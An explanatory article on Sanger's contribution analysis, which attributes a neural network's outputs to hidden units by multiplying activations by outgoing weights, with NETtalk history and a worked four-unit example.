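# Contribution analysis: attributing a neural network's outputs to its hidden units by multiplying activations and outgoing weights

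## What problem does contribution analysis address?

Contribution analysis is a method for finding out how a neural network's internal units affect its outputs. It scores a unit by multiplying the unit's activity on a given input by the strength of its connection to the output. Dennis Sanger introduced it in 1989. By then researchers could train small networks to do fairly hard tasks, but they often could not explain how a trained network did them. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989) raised this question in *What's hidden in the hidden units?*, published that August in the computing magazine *BYTE*.

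Psychologists were building networks as models of reading and other mental skills, but a network explains little about a skill if nobody understands how the network works. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* gives two more reasons to understand networks. People need grounds for trusting a safety-critical system, and lenders in some countries must give a reason for refusing credit, which a network's output alone does not supply.

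### How a feedforward network computes

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, which Hinton's (1989) survey of learning procedures calls its "state" or "activity level". In a feedforward network, activations flow in only one direction, from input units, which describe the case at hand, through hidden units to output units, which hold the network's answer.

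Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up or down. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, sums the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias. For an output unit $k$ the result is the net input

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk}\, a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of sending unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. Hidden units do the same sum over the units that feed them. Each unit then puts its sum through a nonlinear function to get its own activation. Networks of the 1980s mostly used the sigmoid,

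$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Many later networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) in their hidden layers, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends: raising the net input from 0 to 1 lifts the activation from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.005. A unit out on the flat part is "saturated", and further input hardly moves it.

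To train such a network, a researcher assembles training patterns (settings of the input units) and, for each pattern, a target value for every output unit. The weights start out small and random. A learning algorithm, usually back-propagation, compares the outputs with the targets, computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Because the researcher sets targets only for the output units and doesn't specify what the hidden units should respond to, the researcher has to discover each hidden unit's role after training.

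### NETtalk

Sanger examined a small version of NETtalk, one of the best-known networks of the time. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, built the original to turn written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. English suits this task because its spelling mixes rules with exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have".

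NETtalk's task is to give the phoneme for the middle letter of a seven-letter window, with the three letters on either side as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 in all. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Of the outputs, 21 stand for articulatory features such as voicing, place in the mouth and vowel height, and the other five for stress and syllable boundaries. For the "b" in "bet", the target has the units for "voiced", "labial" and "stop" on and the other articulatory units off. The experimenters treated the phoneme whose code was closest in angle to the actual outputs as the network's guess.

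The network has 16,240 weights from inputs to hidden units and 2,080 from hidden units to outputs. Each of its 309 units also has an adjustable threshold (a bias with its sign reversed), for a total of 18,629 parameters.

Hidden units made the network much more accurate. On the 1,000 most common English words, a version with no hidden units levelled off at 82% of phonemes correct, while a version with 120 reached 98%. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained the network on a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, which even their largest version was too small to memorise. They estimated that the dictionary contained nearly 2,000,000 bits of information, while the weights of the 80-unit network held about 80,000. Yet after five training passes through the dictionary, the 120-unit version got 90% of the phonemes right. The network had evidently learned regularities in English spelling and stored them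 in its weights, but it was hard to tell which regularities it had learned and where they were stored.

### Diagrams of the weights

The obvious way to find out what a network's hidden units do is to look at the weights, since they are all that training changes. Geoffrey Hinton pioneered drawing each weight as a square whose size shows its magnitude and whose colour shows its sign. In a network with only a few hidden units, a reader can sometimes tell from the drawing what each unit does.

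Weight diagrams become much less useful as networks grow. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, grant that the diagrams occasionally yield an insight, but find that they usually show how complicated the pattern of weights is and how much it varies between networks trained on the same problem. For example, when Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three copies of NETtalk from different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different. They could not find units in different copies that had the same function, so the copies did not just have the same units in a different order.

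### Clusters of hidden activations

The other approach ignores the weights and records the hidden units' activations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg displayed the activations of all 80 hidden units for each letter of each word. On average, about 20% of the units were highly active for a given input, and most of the rest were nearly inactive. One unit responded only to vowels, but most units were involved in more than one regularity, so describing them one at a time would explain little.

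They therefore turned to cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences (such as the letter "p" sounding as /p/), they averaged the activation of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. The clustering procedure merged the closest lists, then the resulting groups, until they formed a single tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It then divided the vowels by letter and grouped the consonants more by similarity of sound. Cluster analysis improved on weight diagrams because it found the same hierarchies, apart from some details, in all three copies of the network despite their unrelated weights.

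### Principal component analysis

A second statistical tool, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which a table of numbers varies. Sanger later applied it to contributions.

A network with two hidden units might produce the activations (0.1, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9) for four input patterns. If we plot each pattern as a point, with one unit's activation on each axis, the points stretch along the diagonal because the two activations tend to rise and fall together. This diagonal is the first principal component, the line through the average point along which the data spread the most. The second component is perpendicular to the first and captures the remaining spread.

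Each pattern has a score on each component, which is its position along that line, measured from the average. On the first component, the pattern (0.9, 0.9) scores about 0.57, the pattern (0.1, 0.1) scores about −0.57, and the two middle patterns score zero. The second component separates those middle two. Each unit has a loading on each component, which is its weight in that component. Both units load equally on the first component, so a high score means that both are active. The variance is 0.16 along the first line and 0.01 along the second, so the first component accounts for about 94% of the total, and describing each pattern by its first score alone would lose very little. The calculation is the same with 80 hidden units, although the patterns can no longer be plotted.

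Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, used factor analysis, a related method that starts from principal components and rotates them to make them easier to interpret. Loadings here are correlations between a variable and a factor, a common alternative to the weights above. The variables were ten vowels, each represented by its average pattern of hidden activations, in a version of NETtalk whose outputs coded whole phonemes rather than articulatory features. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The vowels of "boot" and "book", which speakers make towards the back of the mouth, both had loadings of about 0.9 on one factor. Low vowels loaded highly on another. Front vowels loaded highly on the third, as did the vowel in the second syllable of "women", an exception to this pattern.

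The hidden activations reflected the way people produce vowels, even though the phoneme coding made no reference to tongues or mouths. Rosenberg later found a less surprising source for much of this pattern. The simple correspondences between English vowels and their spellings already largely contain place of articulation and, to some extent, vowel height.

### What weights and activations leave out

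Neither a weight diagram nor a display of activations combines the two quantities that determine what an output unit receives from a hidden unit. A hidden unit with a large value for one may have a tiny value for the other. For example, a unit with a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.02 adds 0.1 to the output's net input, while a unit with a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 0.6 adds 0.9. A weight diagram would make the first unit more prominent. A display of activations would make the second more prominent, but it would give equal prominence to a third unit with an activation of 0.6 and a weight of almost zero.

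Cluster analysis and principal component analysis also ignore outgoing weights, treating every hidden unit's activation alike. Bullinaria trained a NETtalk-style network with 300 hidden units on 2,998 one-syllable words until it pronounced all of them correctly. Cluster analysis of the hidden activations nevertheless placed "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", as if the network had learned the rules but not the exceptions. Principal component analysis made similar mistakes, partly because the first three components together covered only about 24% of the variance. A small difference in hidden activations can determine the pronunciation if it falls on units with the right outgoing weights, but such a difference can't be identified without taking those weights into account.

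Network design also limits the analysis of hidden activations. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane point out in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* that this analysis suits networks with a single hidden layer. When some connections bypass the hidden units, the hidden activations omit part of the network's computation.

In ablation, the experimenter instead removes a unit's influence by fixing its activation, at zero or at its mean, and observes the change. Mozer and Smolensky proposed an early form of this in *Skeletonization*, partly because they found that networks, like brains, look from the inside like "a big pile of goo". They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They argued that outgoing weights are a poor guide to relevance for several reasons. The effects of several large weights may cancel, the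 receiving units may already be saturated or have only weak connections onward, and a unit whose activation hardly varies does nothing that a bias could not do.

Ablation answers the question directly, but each unit requires its own pass through the training patterns, so a network with $n$ units and $p$ patterns needs on the order of $n \times p$ presentations. Mozer and Smolensky considered this too much computation, so they approximated relevance using the derivative of the error. Relevance is also a single number per unit, which measures how much removing the unit increases the error but doesn't show which outputs the unit affected or on which inputs.

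Sanger's method keeps that detail without removing anything, using only the network's weights and its activations from an ordinary run. As Shultz and Elman describe the 1989 proposal, Sanger multiplied each hidden unit's activation by its weight to an output unit, and gave the product a sign based on whether it moved that output towards or away from its target. He then collected these contributions for every output unit, hidden unit and input pattern, and applied principal component analysis to find which hidden units acted together on an output and how each hidden unit affected the different outputs.

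## How is a contribution computed?

For input pattern $i$, the contribution of sending unit $j$ to output unit $k$ is the unit's activation on that pattern times its weight to that output:

$$c_{ijk} = a_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

The weights stay fixed after training but a unit's activation changes with the input, so the unit can contribute a lot to an output for one input and almost nothing for another. A unit also makes a separate contribution to each output, because it has a separate weight to each. The sending unit is usually a hidden unit, but the formula also applies to an input unit with a direct connection to the output.

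*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to describe the factors. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. An activation reflects only the receptive field. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the projective field is the list of its outgoing weights, so multiplying the activation by those weights combines the two fields.

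A positive contribution raises the output's net input and a negative one lowers it. If activations can't fall below zero, as with the ReLU or a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, a contribution never has the opposite sign to its weight. A very active unit may therefore be lowering an output, which a display of activations alone would not show. Other networks allow negative activations, such as those Mozer and Smolensky simulated with activations between −1 and 1. In such a network, the sign of the weight alone doesn't give the sign of the contribution. A unit with an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −2, for example, contributes +1.6.

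### Adding up the contributions

The contributions to an output, together with its bias, add up exactly to its net input:

$$z_{ik} = b_k + \sum_j c_{ijk}$$

This is just the formula for the net input with each product called a contribution. It is exact for every pattern, in both trained and untrained networks.

The bias is the only part of the net input that doesn't come from a sending unit, but an analyst can treat it as a unit whose activation is always 1 and whose weight is $b_k$. Shultz and Elman do this, so a "bias unit" appears in their results beside the input and hidden units. Bullinaria instead subtracts a threshold from the sum.

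Because the contributions add up, they share a common scale. A contribution of +2 from one unit cancels a contribution of −2 from another, and the joint contribution of ten units is the sum of their separate contributions. Weights and activations lack this property. For example, the sum of ten units' weights doesn't correspond to anything in the network's computation.

Contributions can be added together only before the output unit applies its nonlinearity. Each one measures how much a hidden unit raises or lowers the output unit's input. The resulting change in the output also depends on the other inputs, because a saturated output barely responds.

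### A network with four hidden units

This example works through the full calculation for an invented network with four hidden units, H1 to H4, and two sigmoid output units, A and B. The table gives the hidden activations on four input patterns, followed by the weights and biases.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, pattern 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Activation, pattern 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
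| Activation, pattern 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Activation, pattern 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| Weight to A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Weight to B | −1.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

On pattern 1, H1 contributes 0.05 × 6.0 = 0.30 to A. H2 contributes 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18, H3 contributes 0.90 × 2.0 = 1.80, and H4 contributes 0.90 × 3.0 = 2.70. These add up to 4.98. The bias of −4.0 brings the net input down to 0.98, and the sigmoid turns that into an output of 0.73. The same steps for the other patterns give all the contributions to A:

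| Pattern | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Bias | Net input of A | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 2.70 | −4.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2.70 | −4.00 | −0.61 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 2.70 | −4.00 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2.70 | −4.00 | −0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.185 | 1.00 | 2.70 | −4.00 | 0.26 | |

For A, the largest weight, mean activation and mean contribution each belong to a different hidden unit. H1 has the largest weight, 6.0, but it is nearly inactive, so its mean contribution is 0.375. H2 has the largest mean activation, 0.925, but its weight is so small that its mean contribution, 0.185, is the lowest of the four. H4 has the largest mean contribution, 2.70, about seven times that of H1.

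But H4's activation is 0.90 on every pattern, so its contribution never varies, and raising A's bias from −4.0 to −1.3 would have the same effect. Almost all the variation in A comes from H3. Between patterns 1 and 2, H3's contribution falls by 1.60 and A's net input falls by 1.59. The full table shows this variation, which an average over patterns hides.

The contributions to B use the same activations with different weights:

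| Pattern | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Net input of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −2.70 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.475 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 1.025 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.45 | −2.70 | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.475 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 1.025 | 0.74 |

H3 also accounts for most of the variation in B, but in the opposite direction. When H3 is active, it raises A and lowers B.

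Bullinaria also divides each contribution by the total, including the threshold. For A on pattern 1, the total is 0.98, so the ratio is about 2.8 for H4, 1.8 for H3, 0.3 for H1, 0.2 for H2 and −4.1 for the bias. Apart from rounding, the five ratios add up to 1. A ratio above 1 means that the other terms add up to a value of the opposite sign. The ratios grow without limit as the total approaches zero, so a very large ratio may reflect a nearly balanced sum rather than an unusually large contribution.

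### The procedure and its cost

For a network of any size with this layout, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run each input pattern through the trained network once, and store the activation of every unit that connects to an output.
2. Take the matrix of weights from those units to the outputs.
3. Multiply each stored activation by each of that unit's outgoing weights, and keep the products separate.
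4. As a check, add up the products for each pattern and output, add the bias, and compare the result with the net input that the network computed.

With $p$ patterns, $n$ sending units and $m$ outputs, the activations form a $p \times n$ table and the weights form an $n \times m$ table. Contribution analysis multiplies each activation by each of that unit's outgoing weights and keeps the products separate, giving a three-dimensional array of $p \times n \times m$ numbers. Matrix multiplication also sums these products over the sending units, giving a $p \times m$ table of net inputs (before the biases).

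The invented network has an array of 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 contributions. In Bullinaria's reading network, 300 hidden units, 76 output units and 12,744 patterns (one for each letter of the training words) give an array of about 291 million.

An analyst does not need to store every contribution. For any one output, the contributions are the table of activations with each unit's column multiplied by that unit's weight to the output. In Bullinaria's network, about 3.8 million activations and 22,800 weights are enough to regenerate any part of the array. The array therefore contains no information beyond the activations and weights, but it puts the units on a common scale, so that a unit with a large weight can be compared directly with a unit with a large activation.

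The calculation takes little time because the network already forms each of these products when it computes its net inputs. Analyzing $p$ patterns takes $p$ forward passes, while ablation takes about $n \times p$. For Bullinaria's network, contribution analysis takes 12,744 passes and ablation about 3.8 million.

The size of the array is a more serious obstacle in large image classifiers. Melander and colleagues used 50,000 images to study ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each class has an output unit, and a softmax function converts the net inputs of these units, called logits, into probabilities. The researchers summed contributions within each channel, a group of units that respond to the same feature at different places in the image. Even so, a full array would need 50 million numbers (50,000 images times 1,000 logits) for every channel in a layer.

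Melander and colleagues wanted to break the contributions down into recurring patterns, but judged this intractable for a three-dimensional array. They therefore computed each image's contributions only to the top logit, which belongs to the class the network favoured most. This leaves 50,000 numbers per channel, which they found sufficient to reconstruct the contributions accurately. However, the table does not show how a channel affected the other logits. For an image that the network classifies as a panda, it shows each channel's effect on the panda logit, but not whether the channel also lowered the logits of other animals.

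### Sanger's sign factor

The plain product shows whether a unit raises or lowers an output, but not whether the output ought to go up or down. If the target is 0, a unit that lowers the output is helping. Sanger therefore included the target in his definition. In the form that Shultz and Elman report, his contribution was

$$(2t_{ik} - 1)\, a_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

where $t_{ik}$ is the target for output $k$ on pattern $i$. The factor $2t_{ik} - 1$ equals +1 when the target is 1, and −1 when the target is 0. A positive result then always means a push towards the target.

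Shultz and Elman's own networks had targets of −0.5 and +0.5, so they used $2t_{ik}$, which again gives −1 or +1. Both expressions depend on how the targets are coded. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, for instance, $2t - 1$ gives −0.8 and +0.8, and every contribution shrinks by a fifth.

Authors use "contribution" for both quantities. Shultz and Elman include the sign of the target, while Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, define a contribution as the plain product. Reserving "contribution" for the plain product and calling Sanger's version a "target-signed contribution" helps keep the two apart.

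Suppose that, in the invented network, A should be on for patterns 1 and 3 and off for patterns 2 and 4, and that B should do the reverse. H3 contributes −2.70 to B on pattern 1. B's target there is 0, so the target-signed contribution is +2.70. It is positive because H3 pushes B toward its target by keeping it off.

On pattern 2, A's target is 0, and the target-signed contributions of H1 to H4 are −0.30, −0.19, −0.20 and −2.70. All four hidden units push A away from its target, yet its output of 0.35 is on the correct side of 0.5 because the bias outweighs them. After the same change of sign, the bias is +4.00, which brings the total to +0.61. Anyone who looked only at the hidden units would wrongly expect A to fail on this pattern.

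The sign factor also changes which hidden unit ranks first on average. H4's target-signed contributions to A are 2.70, −2.70, 2.70 and −2.70, which average zero, and H3 now ranks first with an average of 0.80. H4's average is zero because A's target is 1 on exactly half of the patterns. If the target were 1 on three of the four, H4 would average 1.35. H4's activation is the same on every pattern, so all the variation in its target-signed contributions comes from the targets.

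### Using the sign of the net input

Bullinaria replaces the sign of the target with the sign of the output's net input:

$$\operatorname{sign}(z_{ik})\, a_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

A positive value now means that the unit pushed the output in the direction it actually went. Bullinaria introduced the factor so that positive contributions would always make the output more accurate, whether the right answer is 0 or 1, but they do so only if the output is on the correct side of 0.5.

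For a sigmoid output with targets of 0 and 1, the two versions agree when the output is on the correct side of 0.5 and have opposite signs when it is on the wrong side. With Sanger's factor, the terms, including the bias, sum to $(2t_{ik} - 1)\, z_{ik}$, which is positive for a correct output and negative for a wrong one. With Bullinaria's factor, they sum to $|z_{ik}|$, the size of the net input, which is never negative and so does not indicate whether the output is wrong.

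Patterns 2 and 4 of the invented network produce identical hidden activations, so A gives the same output for both. If A's target on pattern 4 were 1 instead of 0, its output of 0.35 would be wrong. The target-signed contribution of H4 would then be −2.70 on pattern 2 and +2.70 on pattern 4, even though nothing inside the network differs between them. Using the sign of the net input instead would give −2.70 for both patterns.

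Choosing between the sign of the target and the sign of the net input made no difference on the words that Bullinaria's network had learned, since the correct phonemes had positive net inputs and the others had negative ones. The choice would matter after the simulated brain damage, in which Bullinaria scaled down all the weights and thresholds and so pushed the net inputs of the phoneme units downwards. Once a correct phoneme's net input falls below zero, its sign becomes −1 while the sign of the target is still +1.

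The two signs can also disagree when the network's answer is right. Many networks take the most active output as their answer, and the correct output can be the most active with a negative net input if every other output's net input is lower.

Bullinaria's version needs no targets, so an analyst can apply it to unlabeled inputs. Melander and colleagues' choice of the top logit has the same advantage and a similar limitation. When ResNet-50 misclassifies an image, the method measures how each channel contributed to the wrong class. Shultz and colleagues prefer to omit the sign, partly because a network has no access to the targets while it computes its outputs.

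## How do contributions show who is responsible for what?

Even a small network produces more contributions than anyone can read one by one, so the analyst has to summarise them. According to Shultz and Elman, Sanger cut the three-dimensional array of contributions into two-dimensional slices and applied principal component analysis to each.

A slice of the contributions for one output unit has a row for each pattern and a column for each hidden unit. It shows what each hidden unit contributes to that output, which is called distributed responsibility. A slice for one hidden unit also has a row for each pattern, but its columns are the output units. It shows what that hidden unit contributes to each output, which is called local responsibility.

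A network the size of the original NETtalk, with 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, would have 80 hidden-unit slices and 26 output slices, or 106 separate analyses. That is a lot to read, but it separates a unit's role for one output from its role for another. Rosenberg could not make this distinction because he analyzed the hidden activations without the outgoing weights.

### Sanger's study of NETtalk

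Sanger subtitled his paper *A Technique for Assigning Responsibilities to Hidden Units in Connectionist Networks* and tested the technique on a small version of NETtalk. Bullinaria describes this network as a simplified reading model with one hidden layer, and says Sanger used it to illustrate the advantages of analyzing contributions one output or one hidden unit at a time. Shultz and colleagues cite the study to support their conclusion that principal component analysis of contributions is useful.

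These second-hand accounts describe Sanger's method but not his findings. None of them gives the size of the small network, the number of patterns, the number of components he kept or the role he assigned to any hidden unit, so we can't tell from them how much the slices revealed about NETtalk. The invented network with hidden units H1 to H4 and outputs A and B is small enough to show what each slice can reveal.

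### Slices for an output

The slice for output A is the four hidden-unit columns in the earlier table of contributions to A. H3's contribution alternates between 1.80 and 0.20, while H4's stays at 2.70.

Principal component analysis first subtracts each column's average. This turns H4's column into zeros, so H4 doesn't affect the components. The first component accounts for 98% of the variance. Its loadings are 0.995 for H3, 0.09 for H1 and close to zero for H2. Patterns 1 and 3 score about +0.8 on it, while patterns 2 and 4 score about −0.8. So H3 separates these two pairs almost alone. The second component accounts for the other 1.7%. It consists almost entirely of H1 and separates pattern 3 from pattern 1.

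In a larger network, several hidden units often do the same job. If two units with half of H3's outgoing weight each took its place, and both had H3's activations, each would have a loading of about 0.7 on the first component. Sanger was looking for groups like this, whose contributions to an output rise and fall together. (Later work on image networks uses a sparse decomposition for this step instead.)

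These figures come from plain contributions. Including Sanger's sign factor changes the result for A considerably. With the same targets as before, H4's contributions alternate between 2.70 and −2.70 and average zero, so subtracting the average no longer removes them. The first component accounts for 99.9% of the variance, and H4 has the largest loading on it, at 0.93, compared with 0.34 for H3.

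H4 has a high loading because it gives A the largest push towards its target on half of the patterns and the largest push away from it on the other half. The component describes how well the contributions fit the targets, so the high loading doesn't mean that H4 helps the network distinguish between patterns. An analyst who read the component as a description of how the network separates its inputs would pick the wrong unit.

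The effect is strongest when an output is on for about half the patterns. If A's target were 1 on every pattern, the signs would change nothing and H4 would drop out again.

### Slices for a hidden unit

Without target signs, a slice for a hidden unit has a very simple structure. Fix one hidden unit, and write $a_i$ for its activation on pattern $i$ and $w_k$ for its weight to output $k$. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is

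$$c_{ik} = a_i\, w_k$$

A table like this, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, is called an outer product. Every row is the same list of outgoing weights multiplied by a different activation. If we plot the rows as points, with one axis for each output, they all lie on a line through the origin.

The covariances lead to the same conclusion. Subtracting the column averages leaves $(a_i - \bar a)\,w_k$, where $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activation, so the covariance between the columns for outputs $k$ and $l$ is

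$$\operatorname{cov}(c_k, c_l) = \operatorname{var}(a)\, w_k w_l$$

The contributions vary only in the direction of the weight list $w$, so the first component accounts for all of the variance. Its loading for output $k$ is $w_k / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The score of pattern $i$ is $(a_i - \bar a)\lVert w \rVert$.

H3's weights to A and B are 2.0 and −3.0, so its loadings are 0.55 and −0.83. Its scores are +1.44 when it is active and −1.44 when it is not. These loadings and scores are the weights and activations that went into the analysis, rescaled and with an average subtracted. H4's slice has no components because its activation never varies.

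A hidden unit connected directly to the outputs always affects them in the same proportions, because its activation only scales the whole set of effects up or down. The unit therefore can't affect one group of outputs on some inputs and a different group on others.

Any further structure in a hidden-unit slice must therefore come from the target signs. Including them makes each entry $s_{ik}\, a_i\, w_k$, where $s_{ik}$ is Sanger's sign factor, $2t_{ik} - 1$. Signs don't always add structure. For example, A and B have opposite targets on every pattern, so the rows of H3's slice become (1.80, 2.70) and (−0.20, −0.30), which still lie on one line.

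Suppose instead that A's target on pattern 4 were 1, so that A and B should both be on. H4's contributions to A and B, with signs, would then be:

| Pattern | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −2.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.70 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 0.90 |

These rows no longer lie on one line, and the analysis gives two components, which account for 92% and 8% of the variance. Both components come entirely from the targets, because H4 sends 2.70 to A and 0.90 to B on all four patterns.

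In matrix form, the signed slice is

$$D_a\, S\, D_w$$

where $S$ is the table of signs and $D_a$ and $D_w$ are diagonal matrices holding the unit's activations and weights. Multiplying the rows and columns of $S$ by numbers other than zero doesn't change its rank, the number of independent directions in the table. The targets therefore set an upper limit on the number of components, and the limit is the same for every hidden unit. A hidden unit's own activations and weights affect only how the variance divides among those components and which outputs load on them.

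The signed slice can still show where a unit's fixed set of effects suits the task. For example, a hidden unit in NETtalk might have positive weights to the outputs for "voiced", "labial" and "stop". When it is active for the sound /b/, all three contributions push the outputs towards their targets. If it is also active for /p/, which is labial and a stop but not voiced, its contribution to "voiced" pushes that output away from its target, and some other unit or the bias has to outweigh it. This appears as a change of sign in one column of the signed slice, whereas the plain slice shows only that the unit was active both times.

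Sanger's hidden-unit slices depend on the sign factor that Shultz and colleagues recommend dropping. They could drop it without losing much because they had also given up slicing and instead analyzed all the contributions together in one two-dimensional table.

### Averages for each unit and output

An analyst who only wants to know which hidden units matter for which outputs can skip principal component analysis and average over the patterns. Plain averages let positive and negative contributions cancel, so a common choice is the mean absolute contribution, which ignores the signs. Another is the standard deviation, which measures how much a contribution varies from pattern to pattern. For the invented network, they are:

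| Hidden unit | Mean absolute contribution to A | Mean absolute contribution to B | Standard deviation for A | Standard deviation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 0.022 |
| H2 | 0.185 | 0.463 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| H3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| H4 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Each column shows the distributed responsibility for an output, and each row shows the local responsibility of a hidden unit. By mean absolute contribution, H4 ranks first for A and H3 ranks first for B. By standard deviation, H3 ranks first for both and H4 scores zero.

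The mean absolute contribution is useful for explaining how A reaches its level, and the standard deviation for explaining how the network distinguishes patterns. Neither shows whether contributions are positive or negative. For example, H3's mean absolute contribution to B is 1.50, but all of its contributions to B are negative.

### How many units share the work?

To compare hidden units on a single pattern, we can divide each absolute contribution by the sum of all the absolute contributions to that output. For A on pattern 1, H4's share is 54%, H3's is 36%, H1's is 6% and H2's is 4%. Unlike Bullinaria's ratios to the net input, these shares can't exceed 100% or fall below zero. They depend on whether the sum includes the bias. If we include the bias of −4.0, the bias's share is 45% and H4's falls to 30%.

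A single number can summarise how evenly the hidden units share the work. The effective number of units for output $k$ on pattern $i$ is

$$N_{ik} = \frac{\left(\sum_j |c_{ijk}|\right)^2}{\sum_j c_{ijk}^2}$$

The effective number is 10 if ten hidden units make contributions of equal size, and 1 if only one unit contributes. For A on pattern 1, the absolute contributions add up to 4.98 and their squares add up to 10.65, so the effective number is 4.98² / 10.65, or about 2.3. Four units contribute, but their contributions are about as concentrated as those of 2.3 equal units. On pattern 2, where H3 is nearly inactive, the effective number falls to 1.5.

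The effective number of units depends on whether the analyst averages over patterns before or after applying the formula. Suppose four hidden units each make the only contribution on one of four patterns, and these contributions are equal in size. Applying the formula to each pattern and then averaging gives 1, because one unit handles each input. Averaging the absolute contributions first gives four equal means and an effective number of 4, because the task as a whole is spread over four units.

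The same formula can measure how widely one hidden unit spreads its effects over the outputs. Without target signs, the unit's activation appears in every term and cancels, so the result depends only on its outgoing weights. The result is 1.9 for H3 and 1.3 for H1 on any pattern where the unit is active. This follows from the outer product, in which a unit's activation scales its effects on all outputs equally.

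### Cancellation

All of these measures of size can be misleading when contributions cancel. On pattern 1, B receives −0.05, 0.45, −2.70 and 0.90 from the four hidden units. The absolute contributions add up to 4.10, but the net input is only −1.40, because H2 and H4 cancel half of H3's contribution. H4 makes up 22% of the absolute total even though its contribution is positive and the net input is negative.

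We can measure how much the contributions cancel by dividing the absolute value of their sum by the sum of their absolute values. A value of 1 means no contributions cancel, and a value near zero means nearly all of them do. For B on pattern 1, the value is 1.40 / 4.10, or 0.34. For A on the same pattern, it is 1 if we count only the hidden units, but 0.11 if we include the bias, which cancels most of what they contribute.

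Cancellation can be much worse than this. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, and their weights to an output are +5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so together they have no effect on the output. Yet they may have the largest mean absolute contributions in the network, and both count fully toward the effective number.

Principal component analysis doesn't remove the problem. The two units' contributions are equal and opposite, so if they vary a lot, they produce a large component with loadings of +0.71 and −0.71. An analyst could easily mistake this component for the main thing the network does.

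Adding up a component's loadings reveals the mistake. The net input is the sum of the contributions, so a component changes it by the pattern's score times the sum of the loadings. For the mirror-image pair, the loadings add up to zero, so the component doesn't change the net input. A component can therefore explain most of the variance in the contributions and still have little effect on the output. For the first component of A's plain slice, the loadings add up to 1.08, and pattern 1 has a score of 0.79, so the component raises A's net input 0.86 above its average. The second component lowers it by 0.14. Together they account for the whole difference between A's average net input of 0.26 and its net input of 0.98 on pattern 1.

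In another analysis, Bullinaria avoided cancellation by adding up all the contributions to each phoneme to get its net input, then plotting the net inputs of two phonemes against each other. In the plot for the vowels of "pint" and "tint", the words, including the exceptions that cluster analysis had misplaced, fell into two clearly separate groups. Exceptions such as "pint" tended to lie near the border of their group. The sums don't show which hidden units were responsible, but the weights give a little information about this. The 38 lists of weights to the phonemes were nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean angle of 84°, so different phonemes relied on largely unrelated mixtures of the same 300 hidden units.

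### Network size

How evenly hidden units contribute to the output depends partly on how many the network has. Bullinaria examined this in a simple model by counting the patterns on which at least one contribution was larger than the total net input, including the threshold. The output for such a pattern depends on that one contribution.

This was true of every pattern in networks with the minimum number of hidden units for the task, and of none in networks with more than about 150. Bullinaria also tried cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.3 times the total, and the number of affected patterns again fell as networks grew. Bullinaria found it worrying that a network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to become reasonably distributed and robust.

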